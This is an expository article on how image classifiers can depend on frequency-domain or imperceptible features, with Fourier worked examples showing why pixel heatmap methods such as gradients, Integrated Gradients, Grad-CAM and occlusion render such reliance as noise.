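# Image classifiers that rely on frequency patterns and imperceptible features, and why pixel heatmaps do not show it

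## Background: images as sums of waves, and what a pixel heatmap measures

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, container ship or malignant mole. To find out what a score is based on, auditors usually draw a pixel heatmap, also called a saliency map or pixel attribution. This is a second picture that gives each pixel or region a number for its part in the score. In a picture of a mole, the classifier looks sound if the highest numbers are on the mole, and faulty if they are on a ruler that the doctor laid beside it.

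Checking a heatmap works when the evidence is in a particular part of the image. Some classifiers rely on patterns spread across the whole image, such as a faint ripple or a slight excess of fine grain. Someone auditing such a model sees high accuracy on the test images and heatmaps that look either harmless or like static. Static is weak evidence of a problem, because heatmaps of ordinary models often look like that too. The problem shows up only when the model is given images in which the pattern is missing or appears with the wrong class, for example because they come from a different camera.

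Describing such patterns takes a second way of writing down an image, as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels.

### The Fourier transform of an image

Spatial frequency is the number of times a brightness pattern repeats across the image. A sky that slowly darkens toward the top has a low frequency, while hair, fabric and sensor grain have high ones. Any digital image equals a weighted sum of sinusoidal waves of different frequencies and directions. The University of Auckland's lecture notes *Spatial Frequency Domain* point out that converting between pixels and waves loses no information in either direction. A network that receives the pixels therefore also receives all the information in the waves.

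Take a gray image $f(x,y)$ of $M \times N$ pixels, with $x$ running from 0 to $M-1$ and $y$ from 0 to $N-1$, and write $\theta=2\pi(ux/M+vy/N)$ for the angle that a wave has reached at pixel $(x,y)$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x,\,y} f(x,y)\,(\cos\theta-j\sin\theta), \qquad j^2=-1.$$

Each $F(u,v)$ is a Fourier coefficient: a complex number for the wave that completes $u$ cycles along one axis and $v$ along the other. The formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, with that wave and adds up the products. The inverse transform rebuilds the image by adding up the waves, with $u$ running over the same range as $x$ and $v$ over the same range as $y$:

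$$f(x,y)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,\,v} F(u,v)\,(\cos\theta+j\sin\theta).$$

Every pixel enters every coefficient, and every coefficient reaches every pixel. (A color image has three such arrays, one per channel.)

The size of a coefficient, $|F(u,v)|$, is the wave's amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is its power. The coefficient is a complex number, and its angle is the wave's phase, which determines where the crests fall. According to the course page *Fourier transform*, sliding an image sideways changes only the phases, provided the part that drops off one edge comes back at the other. The amplitudes therefore measure how much of a pattern an image contains, not where the pattern is. According to the University of Auckland notes, an image without its phases is unrecognizable, while an image without its amplitudes still shows the boundaries of objects.

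Because pixels are real numbers, the coefficients come in conjugate pairs. $F(-u,-v)$ has the same amplitude as $F(u,v)$ and the opposite phase, where $-u$ stands for the index $M-u$. Edits that break this pairing make the inverse transform return complex numbers instead of gray levels. Indices above $M/2$ represent negative frequencies, so the highest frequencies are in the middle of the raw array. Most software shifts the array for display to put zero frequency in the center, and confusing the two layouts turns a filter for slow waves into a filter for fast ones.

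A row of eight pixels is enough to see all this at work. Take an average gray level of 100, add a slow wave of height 10 that completes one cycle, and add a fast wave of height 2 that flips at every pixel:

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 10 | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 | −10 | −7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Fast wave | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Row | 112 | 105.1 | 102 | 90.9 | 92 | 90.9 | 102 | 105.1 |

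The one-dimensional transform of the bottom line has four nonzero coefficients. The coefficient $F(0)=800$ is eight times the average. The slow wave appears as the pair $F(1)=F(7)=40$, and the fast wave appears only as $F(4)=16$, because index 4 is its own partner in a row of eight. Setting $F(4)$ to zero and transforming back leaves the slow wave on its gray background. This changes all eight pixels by 2 gray levels each, which nobody would notice on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

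That last step is an example of filtering, which means multiplying each coefficient by a factor $H(u,v)$ and transforming back. An ideal low-pass filter blurs the picture by setting $H=1$ up to some radius $r_0$ and $H=0$ beyond it, where the radius $r=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is the distance from zero frequency. A high-pass filter does the reverse, leaving edges and grain. A band-stop filter removes a frequency band, the ring between two radii. Sharp cutoffs also create ripples beside the edges of objects. These matter to an auditor because a score may change due to the ripples rather than the missing frequencies. The Butterworth low-pass filter, $H=1/(1+(r/r_0)^{2n})$, reduces the ripples by falling off gradually, but a larger $n$ makes it steeper and brings them back.

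In photographs of natural scenes, low-frequency waves are by far the strongest. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the usual approximation that power falls with frequency $r$ as $1/r^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ around 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured 12,000 patches of 128 × 128 pixels from the van Hateren collection of photographs and found $\alpha$ close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. Other sources quote the exponent for amplitude, which is half as large. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) puts the amplitude exponent between 0.8 and 1.5 (1.6 to 3 for power), with a peak at 1.2. When $\alpha$ is 2, a wave with ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the power and a tenth of the amplitude.

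These figures are per coefficient, and there are many more fast waves than slow ones. In a square image, only about a fifth of the coefficients lie within half the highest horizontal frequency. A landscape contributes little at high frequencies, so a ripple of height 2 can be the strongest signal there, even though the landscape's slow shading would hide a ripple of the same height at low frequencies. A network that can separate frequencies may then be able to use the fast ripple easily as a cue.

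### What the heatmap methods compute

Write $S(x)$ for the score that a network gives to one class when its input is the image $x$, with pixels $x_1,\dots,x_n$.

The oldest of the common heatmaps for deep networks shows the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, $S(x)=w\cdot x+b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives $\partial S/\partial x_i$. The heatmap shows their absolute values, taking the largest of the three channels in a color image, and requires only one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to mark the object's location, which was reasonable for photographs of objects. Boxes drawn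 from their maps had an error of 46.4 percent in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, although the network was trained without boxes. The winner, whose training did include locations, had an error of 29.9 percent. However, the gradient measures the effect of a slight change to a pixel, which can differ a lot from how much the pixel's current value contributed to the score.

Gradient times input estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its derivative by its value. In a linear model the products add up to the score, apart from the constant $b$. In a network they can be badly wrong, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave a one-variable example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their function $f(x)$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the output is 1, entirely because of $x$, but the gradient is zero, so gradient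 times input is zero too.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, typically a black one, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the path from 0 to 2 spends half its length on the slope, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, a black pixel always gets zero attribution with a black baseline, regardless of its role in the classification.

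SmoothGrad is an add-on to such methods that averages the heatmaps of several copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual noise strength as 10 to 20 percent of the image's brightness range, or roughly 25 to 50 gray levels for an image using the full scale. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), reports that the averaging also makes Integrated Gradients maps more visually coherent. Visual coherence differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model uses.

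A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, small grids that record where some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) builds its heatmap from the maps in the last convolutional layer, without going back to the pixels. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and discards negative values. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. On an input 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so the heatmap can't show finer detail.

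Occlusion needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one portion of the image at a time with pixels of a single value and records what happens to the classifier's output. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) notes that covering one region at a time misses interactions between regions, so later methods such as RISE and LIME disturb many regions at once.

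SHAP handles interactions between features with the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It starts from the baseline, switches the features (pixels or regions) to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. It then averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. For $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, too many to compute for the 10,000 pixels of even a 100 × 100 image, so practical versions sample orders or group pixels into regions. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both are computed correctly. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley method attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat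 subjective.

Suppose a detector scores the eight-pixel row by the strength of its fast wave, $S=x_0-x_1+x_2-\dots-x_7$, which comes to 16. The gradient heatmap is flat, with a 1 at every pixel. Gradient times input gives 112, −105.1, 102, −90.9 and so on. Because the detector is linear, Integrated Gradients, one-pixel occlusion and Shapley values, all with a black baseline, give the same numbers. These sum to 16, but each entry's size is the pixel's brightness, and the detector ignores the row's overall brightness.

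### Frequency shortcuts and non-robust features

Two kinds of hidden reliance come up again and again in this field, and people often run them together.

A frequency shortcut is any small set of frequencies that is enough for a model to assign a class, whatever else the image shows. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found shortcuts at both low and high frequencies. Some are easy to see if one looks for them, and can be a texture, a color or a rough shape. One of their networks still recognized 80 percent of zebra photographs from 5 percent of the frequencies, and a related model classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with high confidence. Zebra stripes are easy to see, but they are still a shortcut because the network needs so little information that it can ignore the rest of the animal.

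A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse its link to the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes such features as highly predictive, brittle and incomprehensible to people. The paper's definition depends on how large a change is allowed and does not mention frequency, so the same pattern may be robust against changes of one gray level and non-robust against changes of five. Ordinary training rewards whatever predicts the label, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that no person can see.

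The eight-pixel row can contain a frequency shortcut, a non-robust feature, or both. Suppose two classes of rows differ only in the sign of the fast wave. A model that separates them relies on a single coefficient, $F(4)$, which is a frequency shortcut. If an adversary may change each pixel by up to 3 gray levels, $F(4)$ can go from 16 to −8, so the feature is also non-robust. If the fast wave were 40 gray levels high instead of 2, the shortcut would remain, but the same adversary could no longer flip the sign of $F(4)$. If the classes instead differed in the sign of a slow wave only half a gray level high, the feature would be non-robust at the lowest frequency the row can hold.

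A non-robust feature need not be confined to one frequency band. For example, a fixed pattern of random plus and minus signs, one per pixel, could shift each gray level up or down by 1 in one class and leave the other class unchanged. The pattern's power is spread roughly evenly across the spectrum, so removing any one narrow band leaves most of it in place. An auditor who looks only for a decisive band may well find none and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on such a feature.

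"High-frequency", "imperceptible" and "spread out" are separate properties, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. A small sticker with a fine black-and-white checkerboard, on a mid-gray wall, is high-frequency but easy to see and confined to one place. A broad, soft-edged spot in one corner, a single gray level brighter than its surroundings, is also confined to one place, but it is imperceptible and low-frequency. A strong orange cast over the entire photograph is obvious, fully spread out and at the lowest frequency. Blurring the photograph removes the checkerboard but barely changes the spot or the cast. A heatmap might locate the sticker and the spot, but it can't locate the cast, because the cast covers the whole image equally.

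## Why a pixel heatmap turns a spread-out pattern into noise

In the eight-pixel row, the fast-wave detector had a flat gradient map, and its gradient-times-input map mostly showed each pixel's brightness. A full-size image makes such a detector far more reliable but doesn't make its heatmaps any easier to read. Because the detector is linear, a short calculation gives each heatmap exactly, so approximation error can't explain why the heatmaps are hard to read.

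### How a faint wave settles the score

Take a gray image with $N$ pixels in total, with values $x_1,\dots,x_N$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The detector adds up the pixels with weights from a cosine:

$$f(x)=\sum_n w_n x_n, \qquad w_n=\cos(2\pi c_n/8),$$

where $c_n$ is the column of pixel $n$. The weights form vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, or 28 times across an image 224 pixels wide. Now add a faint copy of this wave, with amplitude $e$, to an image $s$, so that $x_n=s_n+e\,w_n$. The score becomes

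$$f(x)=\sum_n w_n s_n+e\sum_n w_n^2=\sum_n w_n s_n+\frac{eN}{2},$$

because a squared cosine averages one half over whole cycles. The wave is positive where the weights are positive and negative where they are negative, so no pixel's share of the wave ever lowers the score.

Suppose the background $s$ is a uniform mid-gray of 0.5 plus independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. The gray contributes nothing, since the positive and negative weights cancel over whole cycles. The noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{N/2}$, because the variances of independent terms add. The wave's contribution therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the standard deviation of the noise's contribution grows only with the square root of that number.

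An image of 224 × 224 pixels has $N=50{,}176$. If the wave has an amplitude of two gray levels, $e=2/255$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 gray levels, the noise is much larger than the wave at any single pixel. But the wave adds $eN/2\approx 197$ to the score, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of only about 16. With a threshold halfway between 0 and 197, the detector would make a mistake less than once in a billion images. On an image of 32 × 32 pixels, the same wave would exceed the noise in the score by a factor of only 1.8, too little for a reliable decision.

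How well a photograph hides the wave depends on the wave's frequency, because photographs, unlike random noise, have more power at low frequencies. Suppose a photograph's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2 and its power falls exactly as $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the frequency in cycles per image. The photograph then typically contributes about $1{,}240/r$ to the score of a detector tuned to frequency $r$. This is 15 at 84 cycles, 44 at 28 cycles and 250 at 5 cycles, while the two-level wave contributes 197.

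Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the same kind of sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why tiny deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. If each of $n$ pixels may change by at most $e$, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score can move by as much as $emn$. Here $m$ is 0.60, so changing each pixel by at most two gray levels can move the score by up to 238, and the cosine moves it by 197. They call the effect "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to whatever best matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

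### What each heatmap shows

The gradient of $f$ with respect to pixel $n$ is $w_n$ for every image. A picture with the wave scores about 197 and a picture without it scores about 0, but both have the same gradient map, so comparing their heatmaps can't show which one contains the wave.

A careful viewer could recognize the stripes if software drew this map at full size and kept its signs. Two common display steps make that harder. One is to take absolute values, which *SmoothGrad* recommends for ordinary photographs because the same object can be lighter or darker than its background. This turns the troughs of the wave into crests, so the column values become 1, 0.71, 0, 0.71 and repeat every 4 pixels. The other is to blur the map or shrink it to fit a page. Any four neighboring columns average 0.60, so the result is a uniform gray.

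Few networks would depend on a single wave. If a detector adds up 50 waves with different directions, frequencies and phases, its weight at each pixel is the sum of 50 unrelated cosines. Such sums closely follow a bell curve, and the gradient map looks like static even at full size and with positive and negative weights distinguished. The map shows the detector's weights exactly, but a Fourier transform describes them more briefly, using only 50 of the roughly 25,000 conjugate pairs of coefficients for an image of this size.

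SmoothGrad does not help. A linear model has the same gradient $w$ for every noisy copy of the image, so averaging the gradients gives $w$ again, regardless of the number of copies or the strength of the noise. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof.

Gradient times input shows $w_n x_n$. At a typical pixel this is about 0.36 in size, while the wave's share of it averages 0.004, roughly ninety times less. Nearly everything in the picture comes from the gray background and its noise, whose contributions cancel when one adds up the whole map. The eye doesn't add up the map, so for a viewer they don't cancel. With Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline determines how much of the background remains. The figures are averages over the random noise:

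| Baseline | Positive entries add up to | Negative entries add up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7,670 | −7,473 | 197 |
| Mid-gray | 1,309 | −1,112 | 197 |
| The same image without the wave | 197 | 0 | 197 |

All three maps satisfy completeness. With a black baseline, the attributions sum to only 1.3 percent of their combined magnitude. The last baseline is ideal, but an auditor who doesn't know about the wave can't construct it. Even with that baseline, the map shows $e\,w_n^2$, which appears as faint stripes of equal strength from edge to edge, and blurring makes them uniform. No baseline can concentrate the evidence in one place, because it is spread across the whole image.

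Multiplying by the input can also make a map look reassuring. Suppose a photograph has a bright object with value 0.8 on a dark background with value 0.2. With a black baseline, the blurred absolute map is 0.48 on the object and 0.12 on the background. The object is four times as bright in the map, even though the detector gives both areas the same weights. *SmoothGrad* describes a similar effect, in which an edge between black and white in the photograph can appear in the product even though the gradient has no edge there.

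Attribution methods can agree on a heatmap that does not reveal the pattern. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-pixel occlusion all give the same unreadable heatmap for the wave detector, just as they agreed for the eight-pixel row. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that these three methods agree for every linear model with a zero baseline. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the score backward through the network one layer at a time, also agree with them under the same conditions, so an auditor who runs all five on the wave detector gets the same heatmap from each.

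*Explaining AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of how convincing such a picture can be. The paper applies LRP to a network that classifies heartbeats in electrocardiograms. For a normal beat, the scores over time highlighted the sharp spike that a cardiologist would also examine. When the researchers converted the scores to frequencies, a large part of them fell on frequency zero, the average level of the signal, which had the highest score for 44.3 percent of the test heartbeats. Judging by the wave detector, a likely reason for the mismatch is that a model that measures the average gives every moment the same weight, so multiplying by the input makes the tallest spike look most important.

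Occlusion also gives a noisy map of a spread-out pattern, even though it changes many pixels at once. If we divide the image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and cover them one at a time with mid-gray, each patch contains 1,024 pixels and exactly four cycles of the wave. Covering a patch removes $512e\approx 4.0$ from the score, or about 2 percent of the response, along with the patch's own noise, which has a standard deviation of 2.3. The highest of the 49 results will typically be around 9 and the lowest around −1. Since plotting software usually stretches its colors over the range of the data, one patch looks hot and another cold purely by chance, and the hot patch will be somewhere else in the next image. Averaging the maps of a hundred images reduces the noise to 0.23 and leaves 4.0 everywhere, which is correct but looks like an empty heatmap. An auditor would have to cover about 25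 patches to bring the score below the threshold, and it hardly matters which ones.

Patch size can affect the score more than the wave does. A patch of 30 × 30 pixels doesn't contain a whole number of cycles, so the background under it no longer cancels. Filling such a patch with black can change the score by as much as 26, several times more than the wave's share. Ancona and colleagues also saw a strong effect of patch size in a real network, where their occlusion maps focused on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large.

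Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, but we can build the same detector as a small convolutional network. A 32 × 32 pixel filter containing four cycles of the cosine moves across the image in steps of 32 pixels. This gives a 7 × 7 feature map, and the score is the sum of its 49 cells. The gradient of the score with respect to each cell is 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map with negative cells set to zero. The feature map contains the same 49 numbers as the occlusion map, including the accidental hot spot, which becomes a smooth blob when the heatmap is enlarged.

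The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, also has a 7 × 7 grid for an image of this size. Seven cells can represent at most three and a half cycles from left to right, and the wave has 28. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) builds sharper maps from earlier layers and gives 56 × 56 as an example of an early layer's resolution, which would be just fine enough for 28 cycles. Because the wave fills the image, the sharper map would still be equally strong everywhere. It would be much better suited to a feature in one place, such as the border of a mole.

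Some quality scores for heatmaps penalize correct maps of spread-out patterns. For example, the complexity score, which Domeniconi and colleagues include in their combined metric, penalizes a map for highlighting a large part of the image. Preferring compact maps makes sense when the evidence is an object, but for the wave detector, a map that correctly covers the whole image scores worse than a wrong map with a single blob.

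### The same attribution in Fourier coefficients

With the transform from the previous section, the detector's score is simply the real part of one coefficient, $F(28,0)$. Because coefficients come in conjugate pairs, this equals

$$f(x)=\tfrac12 F(28,0)+\tfrac12 F(-28,0).$$

When the wave is present, each coefficient in the pair contributes about 98 and the other 50,174 contribute exactly zero, so the auditor sees two dots on a Fourier map. The mid-gray background, which filled the pixel map with large numbers, is now in a single coefficient, $F(0,0)=25{,}088$, which has zero weight in the detector.

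The detector and the total of 197 are unchanged, but the attribution now refers to waves instead of pixels. This change adds no information, and in principle someone could have found the wave by taking the Fourier transform of the signed gradient map. Nobody could do that from a printed heatmap of blurred absolute values.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested a close equivalent of this example. They generated signals of 2,560 time points by adding sine waves and noise, and trained a small network to report which of four frequencies were present. It was right more than 99 percent of the time. When they scored the network's reliance by time point, it was spread "rather uniformly" over the whole signal. Scoring by frequency instead put 94 percent of the positive attribution on the frequencies the network had to detect, or 80 percent when the signals contained heavy noise. With the plain gradient,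 the shares were only 51 and 46 percent, because it doesn't account for how strongly each frequency is present in the signal.

They then planted a shortcut in recordings of spoken digits by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every "zero" in the training data. The resulting network classified 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit the person had said. Its attribution scores across each recording's timeline differed from a normal network's only in the silence before and after the word, which had become relevant. Its scores across frequencies were concentrated between 0 and 50 hertz, where the noise was strongest. An attentive auditor might have noticed that the silence was relevant, but only the frequency scores showed that the network relied on low-frequency noise. Both experiments used one-dimensional signals, so they support the reasoning about images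 but don't test it on images.

### Choosing a basis in which the reliance is sparse

A basis is a set of building blocks for describing an image, such as single pixels or single waves. If $B$ is the matrix that turns a list of coefficients $z$ into an image, then $x=Bz$ and

$$f(x)=w\cdot(Bz)=(B^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot z.$$

Multiplying each coefficient by its weight in that basis gives an attribution with the same total in any basis. People can read the attribution only if it is sparse, meaning that a few entries make up nearly all of the total. A mathematically correct map can therefore still be uninformative to an auditor.

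A detector that looks at a single pixel is the opposite case. Its pixel map has one bright dot, but its weights in the Fourier basis are equally large for all 50,176 coefficients. No weight pattern can be very sparse in both bases, because under an uncertainty principle for the discrete Fourier transform, the number of nonzero pixels times the number of nonzero coefficients is at least $N$, the total number of pixels. A pattern made from one conjugate pair of coefficients must therefore cover at least half of the pixels. An auditor who uses only pixel maps will get an unreadable picture for every model that relies on a handful of waves, and one who uses only Fourier maps will have the same problem with models that rely on stickers or watermarks.

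Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Wave To Explain Them All* that researchers have long overlooked this choice of domain and that pixels fail to capture the structure of an image. The claim about pixels is too strong, because they work well for localized evidence such as a ruler beside a mole. The paper proposes wavelets instead. A wavelet is a short wave with a position as well as a scale, so it suits the many patterns that are neither confined to one point nor spread across the whole image. Vielhaben and colleagues are more cautious and say that the best domain depends on the data. They compared domains by measuring the entropy of each map, which is lower when fewer entries dominate. For a network that recognizes spoken digits, LRP had an entropy of 6.00 over frequency and 6.69 over time, while the plain gradient had 7.66 over frequency and 6.13 over time. Which domain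 gives the sparser map can therefore depend on the attribution method.

A classifier can also rely on a pattern that is spread over many entries in both the pixel basis and the Fourier basis. The pattern of random plus and minus signs from the previous section, for example, looks like noise in both kinds of map. It would show up as a single entry only in a basis that included this exact pattern.

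There is some evidence that large image models often rely on only a small share of an image's frequency components. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vision Transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, needed only 4 percent of the Fourier coefficients to classify 80 percent of ImageNet samples correctly. But photographs concentrate most of their power in a small number of low-frequency waves, so a few percent of the coefficients may well keep a picture recognizable to people too. The result suggests that a Fourier map can have few enough entries to read, but not that the model is using a shortcut.

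Liu and colleagues also think that frequencies are easier to remove cleanly. Setting a wave's amplitude to zero removes it, while a pixel set to black still has a color. This is an advantage in the worked example, where deleting one pair of coefficients removes the wave and leaves the rest of the spectrum unchanged. But the edited picture may still not resemble anything in the training data. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that deleting features in any domain can create unknown artifacts, which may differ between domains.

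### What carries over to a nonlinear network

The linear detector has an unrealistic weakness. If the wave moves sideways by two pixels, a quarter of a cycle, its contribution to the score drops to zero. A more plausible detector also measures the sine, $S=\sum_n \sin(2\pi c_n/8)\,x_n$, alongside the cosine sum $C=f(x)$, and outputs $C^2+S^2$. This is the power of the wave and does not depend on its position. Its gradient at pixel $n$ is

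$$2C\cos(2\pi c_n/8)+2S\sin(2\pi c_n/8).$$

The gradient map is still a wave of the same frequency across the whole image, and in Fourier coefficients it still falls on one conjugate pair. But the wave's strength and position now depend on the image, so the map varies between inputs. The methods also give different totals now. Gradient times input adds up to twice the score, while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline adds up to the score itself. Covering one of the 49 patches now removes about 4 percent of the response instead of 2, so the 49 separate effects add up to nearly twice the total.

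Many image classifiers are built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, so they are linear in pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) show in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that the gradient is constant within each piece, so the arithmetic of the worked example holds exactly there, apart from an added constant. But the pieces are tiny. On three networks for small color photographs, a straight line from a black image to a real one crossed between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces on average. Even between an image and its adversarial copy, the gradient changed by more than 250 percent on average. SmoothGrad can therefore considerably change the map of a real network. Integrated Gradients becomes an approximation, and its usual form had average errors of about 25 to 45 percent. Those runs used enough steps for the attributions to add up to nearly the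 right total, so passing a completeness check doesn't show that the individual pixels' attributions are right.

Sotoudeh and Thakur take the changing gradient as evidence against the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples. The changing gradient rules out the assumption that a real image and its altered copy lie on the same linear piece, but not the weaker idea that many small changes can add up to a large one, which only requires the gradients along the way to point in roughly the same direction. Attacks based on a single gradient do work, and one caused a simple convolutional network to misclassify 87 percent of small color photographs.

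In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) prove that if a network consists only of linear convolutions that move one pixel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges, the inputs it responds to most strongly are single Fourier waves. They warn that this may not hold well for deep nonlinear networks, so they tested some. Adding a single wave that changed each pixel by at most 10 gray levels changed around 40 percent of predictions across various architectures, and raising the limit to 20 changed around 70 percent. Real networks can therefore be sensitive to a wave that covers the whole image. This doesn't prove that they use such waves to recognize a class, since a disturbance can change a model's predictions even if the model never relied on that pattern.

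Occlusion gets less dependable in a nonlinear network. Suppose the network converts the wave detector's score into a probability with a logistic function centered at the halfway threshold, with the noise level of 16 as its scale. Covering one patch then lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.997, so the heatmap looks almost empty even though the wave alone determines the output. Redundancy can hide the effect completely. *Interpreting Interpretations* gives the example of a model that outputs the larger of two inputs. When both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to produce it. A network that scores an image by its strongest patch of ripple would behave in much the same way.

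Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a limit in any network, linear or not. Ancona and colleagues identify another limit that applies to every pixel method, which is that one number per pixel is not enough to describe how pixels act together. The pixel scores in every group add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a contribution wrong, and their maps were full of fine-grained noise. Muzellec and colleagues trace much of this kind of noise to the steps in which a network shrinks its feature maps, so some of it is unrelated to what the model relies on.

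## Decide whether heatmap noise is evidence or an artifact

The wave detector's gradient map was exactly right, even though it looked like stripes or static. Static in a trained network's heatmap may also be right. It may also come from the network's construction, the picture, or the way the network cancels out disturbances. Researchers have proposed five explanations. Several can hold for the same network, but only some mean that the model relies on a fine or faint pattern.

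### The case that the noise is real

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels matched only imperceptible patterns. They argue that heatmap methods that favor maps people find meaningful, such as SmoothGrad, hide features that help the model predict labels. In their view, no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both faithful and meaningful to people, so getting both would require changing how the model is trained.

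Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, make a similar case with measurements. They measure the noise in a gradient map by the average frequency of its power spectrum, which is higher for noisier maps. They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks with ReLU and with a smoothed ReLU that has no sharp corner. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, smoothing ReLU cut the average frequency of the plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad also lowered it for the ReLU network, to 0.286, but its map reflects a smoother function than the one the network computes. The researchers call the difference between the two functions' gradients the "explanation gap". For the network trained with smoothed ReLU, SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency only slightly, from 0.202 to 0.196.

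The experiment shows that some of the noise depends on the activation function, but a drop in gradient noise does not show whether the smoother network stopped using fine detail. "Frequency" has two meanings here, spatial frequency and how abruptly the output changes as pixel values change. A detector that switches on when the average brightness passes 0.5 changes as abruptly as possible, yet its gradient is the same at every pixel. The wave detector has a striped gradient map even though its output changes at a constant rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between the two kinds of frequency for trained networks and images with correlated pixels, but only at the high end of the spectrum. They advise caution because the proof treats networks as kernel methods, a simpler class of models. A gradient can therefore be noisy because the function is jagged, even if the model does not use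 fine detail in the image.

The same distinction explains what SmoothGrad's noise setting does. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, show that taking a gradient amplifies the abrupt parts of a function, while averaging over noisy copies suppresses them. When the method squares the gradients before averaging, it weights each frequency $\omega$ of the function by

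$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the added noise. The weight peaks at $\omega=1/(2\sqrt2\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasizes. They prove that two such maps of the same model and image can contradict each other. An auditor who tries several settings and keeps the most sensible-looking map is therefore choosing which part of the function to see. None of this filters spatial frequencies directly, which is why SmoothGrad left the linear wave detector's stripes untouched.

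### How pooling and striding make noise

Muzellec and colleagues looked for the source of the noise inside the network. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50, averaged the amplitudes over all directions, and fitted a line to the resulting curve. A slope near zero means a lot of high-frequency content. The slope jumped at each max-pooling step between the network's main blocks as they traced the gradient back from the output to the input. Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

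An untrained ResNet50 with random weights showed much the same jumps. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling reduced the high-frequency content. The researchers found the same pattern in VGG16, where moving the pooling window one pixel at a time added less noise than moving it two at a time. Moving it four at a time added no more noise than moving it two.

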